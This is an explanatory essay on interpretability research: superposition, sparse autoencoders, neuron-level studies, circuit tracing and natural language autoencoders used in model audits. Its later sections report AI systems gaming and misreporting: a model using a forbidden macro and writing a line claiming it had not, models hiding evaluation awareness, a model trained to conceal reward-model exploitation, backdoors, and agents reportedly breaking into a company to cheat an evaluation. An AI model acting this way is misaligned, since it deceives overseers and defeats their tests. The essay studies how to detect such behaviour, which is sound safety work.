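Each d is a direction of length 1, and these directions make up the dictionary. Each f measures how active that item is, and b is a constant. An encoder calculates the f's from the activations using f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are parameters. Training minimises

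|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets its weight.

Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than neurons could reproduce the same activations in many ways. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second reproduce the activations exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third direction do too, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours that answer. It is correct if the network stores one feature in the third direction, but wrong if the network stores two separate features that happened to be active together.

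Mathematicians have stronger methods than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for finding sparse combinations. Bricken and colleagues avoided those methods partly because the methods might recover features that the network couldn't access. An SAE has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating features.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

The team trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activations from its one-layer transformer. The smallest dictionary had 512 items, one for each neuron, and the largest had 131,072. Most of the analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 items, many of which had a clear meaning that no single neuron shared.

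Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is really composed of such features or they are only a convenient description. They also failed to find a satisfactory automatic measure of whether an SAE was working. Even so, when they announced the results in October 2023, they said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

In May 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. This showed that SAEs could find recognisable features in a large model, but not that the model stored them in superposition.

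### Evidence for superposition

The best evidence concerns the residual stream. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the token vectors can't all be orthogonal. The model has to distinguish between these tokens, although it is debatable whether every token counts as a feature.

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used token vectors to test the toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling a network's width should roughly halve the interference. If interference causes most of the error, the loss should fall in the same proportion. It did in toy networks that stored most features in superposition, across many distributions of feature frequency. In open language models, the token vectors overlapped about as much as predicted,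 and the loss also fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

This is better evidence than polysemantic neurons, because the toy model was not designed to explain how loss changes with width. But wider language models usually also have more layers, and often more training data, so the trend could have another cause.

Comparing networks provides another kind of evidence. Two networks might store the same features but spread them differently over their neurons. Comparing their neurons would then make the networks look less alike than they are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compared SAE latents instead and found that the similarity between toy models typically rose. It also rose between vision networks, and between vision networks and brains. This fits superposition, but an SAE might also raise the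 scores by bringing out patterns in the images, which would be the same for both networks.

Superposition still has plenty of support. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) use superposition to connect interpretability with long-standing questions about how brains represent information.

### Problems with the dictionaries

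Larger SAE dictionaries often divide the items in smaller ones. If SAEs recovered a network's real units, a larger dictionary should instead add the units that a smaller one missed. In the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The 4,096-item dictionary had three, one responding mainly to the letters, one to the digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. The method provides no way to tell which dictionary has the right number of items.

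The example with activations 3 and 4 helps explain why dictionary items also absorb one another, as when an item for "elephant" activates in place of one for words beginning with "e". The sparsity penalty is lower for one specific item than for two general ones, so it distorts the dictionary as well as making it sparse.

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually lowered a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires SAEs in several layers, which could lower performance further.

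Many papers made this problem look small by comparing the increase in loss from using the SAE with the increase from setting all the layer's activations to zero. If a model's loss were normally 2, rose to 10 with the activations set to zero, and was 2.4 with the SAE, the SAE would "recover" 95 per cent of the loss, although an increase of 0.4 is large for a language model. Bushnaq added that a dictionary could miss half the features, or even 90 per cent of them, and still increase the loss only slightly. Nanda broadly agreed but pointed out that it is hard to convert a change in loss into an equivalent amount of computing power.

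An even more basic test is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model described 100 items from each SAE, and the team tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each item.

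The random models scored much like the trained ones. In a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The random models probably scored as they did because text is already sparse, since any given word is missing from most passages, and a random network preserves some of this structure.

In the random models, the SAE latents mostly responded to one token or a few at every layer, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. SAEs can therefore pick up something that a model has learned, but the usual scores don't show whether they have.

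Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model, and the scores clearly separated the trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in the smallest Pythia models than in the larger ones, so the check became less informative as the networks grew.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers accepted these flaws partly because the alternative, studying neurons, seemed worse. But neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three, including features that a network doesn't represent as directions.

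Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they tried to train networks without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, so that no activations could overlap, the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network is certain of the next token when A is present but has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

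This result depends on the loss used to train language models. With squared error, which Elhage and colleagues used in the toy model, mixed and unmixed neurons may do equally well. The toy model therefore left out a reason for language models to have polysemantic neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers also expected SAEs to produce smaller circuits than neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that much of this advantage came from how researchers had compared the two.

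They tested Llama 3.1 8B on matching verbs to subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". They ranked the model's parts by their estimated influence on this difference, kept the most influential ones and set the rest to their average activations.

Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP layer, after its last set of weights has mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs by changing how they estimated each neuron's influence. The standard method averages derivatives over several steps between two prompts and can be inaccurate in deep models. They instead treated the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed at their current values, which requires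 only one calculation.

About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were then enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The team also studied questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the answer.

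These circuits use the model's own parts, so they don't have the unexplained residue that an SAE leaves. But they don't show that each neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron that helps with verbs might do something unrelated in another context.

### The founding examples

Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field in a 2020 paper on the vision model InceptionV1, but he now thinks they misread it.

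At the time, researchers often studied a neuron by starting with an image of random noise and gradually changing it until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many dogs and cats, so these artificial images tended to acquire fur and whiskers regardless of what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team kept the artificial images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new interpretations of the neurons.

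The well-known neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts seems to detect V shapes. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spray from a fireboat, while round things suppress it. The V-shape explanation is more convincing than a vague phrase that covers both cats and cars, because it also accounts for these other images. A stricter test would measure the neuron's response to plain V shapes and to cat faces with the V removed.

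In the 2020 circuit, a car detector appeared to feed into a group of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature across these neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which helps the network recognise both dogs and cars. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no one who has published one.

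InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata blames this partly on weak tools and partly on the network's design, which made its later layers hard to train well. He finds 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

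He also tried to induce superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. He reports that all ten neurons were interpretable. One of them, which detected curves and rings, had replaced ten curve detectors tuned to different angles.

Narrowing a layer that represents curves is a weaker test of the toy model than it seems, because Elhage and colleagues expected overlap among rare, unrelated features, and curves are common. They also found that a network with very little room for features merges those that always occur together. A fairer test would be to narrow a layer that represents rare things, such as particular animals or objects.

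### Neurons in large language models

In most current language models, an MLP neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata calls these its two poles. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. By comparison, the typical neuron in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

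He attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination was arbitrary. But people can invent a chain between almost any two ideas, so the best evidence that a particular neuron developed this way is a record of how it changed during training.

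The 90 per cent figure also depends on how many weak activations he counts, what he considers one job, and his decision to count a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. In the toy model's simplest case of superposition, two unrelated features point in opposite directions along one dimension. A neuron whose two poles stood for unrelated things would be an example, yet both poles would count as clean.

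Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are grouped into "experts".

For each token, the team ablated the 92.2 per cent of expert neurons with the weakest activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

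They also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested them in three ways:

- Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage, compared with random text. This is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles the description. Passages on closely related subjects would be harder.
- The team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair. Gao favours a test like this, but replacing a whole layer would be much harder than replacing one neuron, because the errors would combine.
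- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the ablation result on 23 open models. For each one, the study measured how many neurons had to stay on per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary models, which have no experts:

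| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model Goodfire tested also has a shared expert that is always on, which Goodfire left untouched. When inneratom-ai included this expert in the count, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent when all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how each model assigns tokens to its experts.

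A rising count doesn't show that neurons are polysemantic, since a larger model may use more knowledge on each token. It does show how much there could be to explain even in a network whose neurons each had a single meaning. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found account for one choice between two forms of a verb, while keeping all of a large model's predictions roughly intact can take hundreds of thousands of neurons.

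### What a neuron contributes

Most earlier research described neurons by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so its output may be simpler than the list of things that activate it. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with Anthropic's Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their work, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, answers three objections to studying neurons.

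The oldest objection to interpreting individual neurons is that the same neuron can activate on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", which refers to the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

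Another objection is that a concept's representation may change from one layer to the next, so understanding one layer's neurons would help little in understanding another's. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. The study confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it. A companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tried using neurons in safety work.

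The 1 per cent figure is lower than most estimates of polysemanticity partly because it classifies neurons by what they add to the output. A neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts counts as having one meaning, although someone looking only at its inputs would call it polysemantic. The figure also depends on the lens, which might miss a second concept that it can't express clearly in tokens.

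### Neurons and the residual stream

The neuron studies and the evidence from token vectors concern different parts of a transformer, so both could be right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model, but not in its MLP neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile.

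Linsefors also cites Bushnaq and colleagues, who decomposed the parameters of a small language model and found fewer active components than neurons in its MLP layers. If the layers computed many features in superposition, one would expect more components than neurons.

The neuron studies also support superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 112 MLP neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, and each neuron adds a vector to the stream. If even a tenth of the neurons each contribute a distinct concept, the stream has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions.

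In most of their experiments, Elhage and colleagues used a network whose hidden layer resembles a transformer's residual stream more than a layer of neurons. The network compressed its features into a vector without applying ReLU to it, so nothing encouraged the features to line up with particular entries. Only their absolute value experiment had features share neurons that performed a computation. Researchers who used the toy model to explain polysemantic neurons were therefore applying it to neuron layers, which it resembles less than it resembles the residual stream.

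Some other results count against neurons as units of explanation without supporting superposition. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early vision model, neurons gave worse explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Principal components are at right angles and can't outnumber the neurons, so the result suggests that features are spread over several neurons but not that they overlap. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, whose design Cammarata blames for much of the confusion.

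*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions whether directions are the right units. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. The first result shows that a direction's effect can change completely with its strength, which neither an SAE nor a simple list of neuron meanings allows for. Because Hewitt searched for these vectors, they don't show that models normally use directions this way.

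### What would settle the question

A clear example of superposition among neurons would be a circuit that does what Olah and Cammarata thought they had found in 2020. Researchers would need to show that:

1. two unrelated features, such as cars and dogs, activate some of the same neurons;
2. later neurons tell the features apart by combining the shared neurons in different ways, so that one feature's contribution cancels out;
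3. disrupting this cancellation makes the later neurons confuse the two features.

In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network, each feature activates its own set of neurons, and these sets overlap. AI agents now make it practical to search for this pattern in many layers of large models by tracing circuits. The search should find many examples if superposition is common among neurons. Finding almost none would make Cammarata's account much more likely, provided the search is thorough and can also find the pattern in toy networks known to contain it.

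Researchers could also compare the two approaches on the same model. They would describe its neurons and an SAE's latents using the same total number of words, replace the real activations with those predicted from each set of descriptions, and see which set left the model performing better. They should also run the comparison on a randomised copy of the model, because the Pythia results show that descriptions can score well even when the model has learned nothing. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure by labelling neurons independently.

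### How far to trust a toy model

Nothing published in 2026 contradicts what Elhage and colleagues showed about their own small networks. But their toy model set out to explain polysemantic neurons in real networks, and researchers had misread some of those neurons. The toy model reproduced such neurons, which made superposition look like the natural explanation, but it couldn't reveal the misreading. Better images of the real neurons or a search for a second circuit like the one from 2020 could have revealed the mistake.

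A toy model deserves more trust when it predicts something that nobody used in designing it. The relation between width and loss is such a prediction, and it seems to hold in real language models. The toy model's pentagons and other regular shapes lack similar evidence so far, and they depend on features being independent, which words in real text are not.

The one-layer language model had only 512 neurons to cover everything in the Pile, so its neurons may have been more likely than a large model's to represent several features each. If so, it was an unusually favourable model for demonstrating SAEs, and the results exaggerated how much larger models needed them. Comparing neurons across a range of model sizes before building tools for the largest ones would have tested this directly.

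## What direct work on large models has delivered

Anthropic designed circuit tracing, its main method for following computations in large models, because it believed that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to serve as the units of an explanation. Even if that belief was wrong, researchers can check the method's findings by intervening in the original model. The case for pragmatic interpretability depends on such findings being useful while most of the network remains unexplained.

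### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLP neurons with learned features. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives. Their tool, a transcoder, instead predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can take the layer's place. In the cross-layer version that the team used, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, the features there have the activations

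aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ),

and the predicted MLP output at layer n is

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ.

The E's and D's are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. A researcher then works through these steps:

1. Train the transcoder on a large amount of text. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
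2. Put the features in place of the MLP neurons, which gives a replacement model.
3. Choose one prompt. Fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, and add a correction wherever the replacement's MLP outputs differ from the original's.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. These contributions form the attribution graph.
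5. Remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output. This usually cuts its size about tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explanation.
6. Group related features by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the contributions easy to add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 3 and a correction contributes 1, the "Austin" feature receives 6, and the sixth that comes from the correction is unexplained.

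After step 3, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original only because the corrections force it to. Running the replacement model without corrections is a fairer test. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the team excluded any on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.

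### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could first identify the state and then recall its capital.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

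The team tested this by pushing groups of features below zero in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain that answer.

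Arora and colleagues later found the same kind of intermediate step in Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary neurons, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on the transcoder.

Using circuit tracing, the researchers also found evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. When Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. The team found such features in about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

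Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models, so other researchers can look for its failures too.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter and still capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

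Part of the trouble is that nobody can interpret the corrections. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from corrections. The share from corrections can be much larger on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was a correction, and the team couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. The transcoder had seen little text like this request, but safety researchers care a great deal about such inputs.

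The copy may also work differently from the original. To test this, the team made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

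The interventions on the original model are less precise than the graphs they support. Researchers usually change a group of features at once, try several layers, and use the one with the largest effect. In the layers before the chosen layer, the procedure itself guarantees that features respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

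Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph can't explain why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. An induction head would attend to that word because it follows an earlier "Aunt", as research on two-layer models had already established. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method is a step backwards in this respect. The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

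Inactive features can matter too, but the graphs normally include only active ones. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

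Even a correct graph may not generalise. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. People had to group several narrower features to represent "say 'during'".

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs are still complicated, and it introduces a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives one activation vector from the model under study and describes it in words. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only its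 earlier layers.

Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The team measures success as

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The team's autoencoders reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the scores improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. It then checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.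 But the summaries may have introduced biases, because the team had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in the text.

### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

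That is probably the method's clearest practical success. Researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look, and the faulty data confirmed their suspicion, so they didn't have to trust the descriptions.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph supported this account, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

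During an audit, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in a task that prohibited them and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. It took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the description for any of them indicated that the model was in an evaluation. More than 5 per cent of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate for internal coding sessions was 4 per cent (two of 50), and both sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

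Nobody can directly observe what the model "believed", so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the rate changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These results support using the rate to compare tests, but not to measure how often the model recognises them.

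### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal, so the correct answer was known. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that described 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained it.

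AI agents then investigated the model. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with the autoencoder could do this without seeing the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help the agents. The autoencoder's training text included none of the documents about the study, but its two halves began as copies of the model under investigation, so they already contained some information from those documents.

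Searching the training data, a simpler method, worked very well when agents could search only the early data, which included the invented study. They usually found the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no advantage. The autoencoder helped when agents had all the training data, because they then tended to search the later stages. It didn't help them find many more of the odd habits, and was mainly useful for connecting a habit they had already noticed with the reason for it.

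The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model yielded descriptions of specific biases but no mention of reward models. An auditor who had tried only that layer could have missed the hidden goal.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a historical work that the passage didn't mention. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by checking the passage, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning in the same way.

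Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some signs of which statements to trust. Broad themes are right more often than names and quotations, and statements that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether a particular statement is true. False statements were about equally common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

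The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might draw conclusions that the original model never drew. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", and part of that might come from the verbaliser. The team thinks this is less likely than if someone asked the model about the conversation, because the verbaliser receives only one activation and not the whole text.

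One experiment provides some evidence that descriptions of activations capture information the model uses. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

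The method also takes a lot of compute. Its main training stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so applying it to every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

Linear probes need much less compute than SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported negative results from using SAEs on practical tasks. In detecting harmful requests, ordinary probes on the model's activations generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of request than probes limited to a few SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes in settings where they might have an advantage, such as when there are few examples or many wrong labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods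 didn't reliably improve results.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways to steer two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs weren't competitive at either steering or detecting concepts. These results support the pragmatic advice to try a prompt first, but prompting won't always work. For example, telling a model that it isn't being tested might make it more suspicious.

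These comparisons undermine the idea that breaking activations down with SAEs makes practical tasks easier. They don't show that looking inside a model is useless, since linear probes read activations too. A probe needs labelled examples of its target, so SAEs could still be useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. The audit of the model with the hidden goal was such a case, and SAEs didn't help there either.

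Shone and Dunlap asked whether a model's own neurons could be used to detect harmful text and steer the model without extra training. They chose neurons based on the text that activated them and what the neurons added to the model's output. In the open models they tested, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

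Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models with deliberately introduced faults, including backdoors (behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger). They then studied models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who saw only the models' low scores on a cybersecurity test could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

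Probes have a more immediate use in detecting reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) identifies a clear signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. The probes don't explain what led a model to cheat, but they can run on far more text than a natural language autoencoder can.

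### What depended on size

The most useful audit results needed a large model, because small networks don't recognise tests or try to mislead graders. The method that produced these results also needed one, because a verbaliser has to be able to write a sensible description of an activation.

Work on small models contributed more to circuit tracing than to natural language autoencoders. Circuit tracing takes the idea of fixing attention patterns from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 work on attention-only models. Bricken and colleagues had also tried learned features on a one-layer model before Anthropic used them on Claude. The researchers who developed natural language autoencoders did use attribution graphs, which come from circuit tracing, to check one of their findings.

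Partial methods have been most convincing when they produced leads that researchers could confirm in another way, as with the mistranslated training data. The evidence about unspoken awareness of tests is weaker because there is nothing comparable to check it against. The descriptions also cover only some of what an activation at one position contains, and they don't show how the model computed that information or will use it.

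The graphs also don't explain the whole network, because each one covers a single token on a single prompt. The transcoder's weights could in principle provide one wiring diagram that applies to every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of its connections hard to understand. Many weights reflect interference between features, and the diagram omits connections that run through attention.

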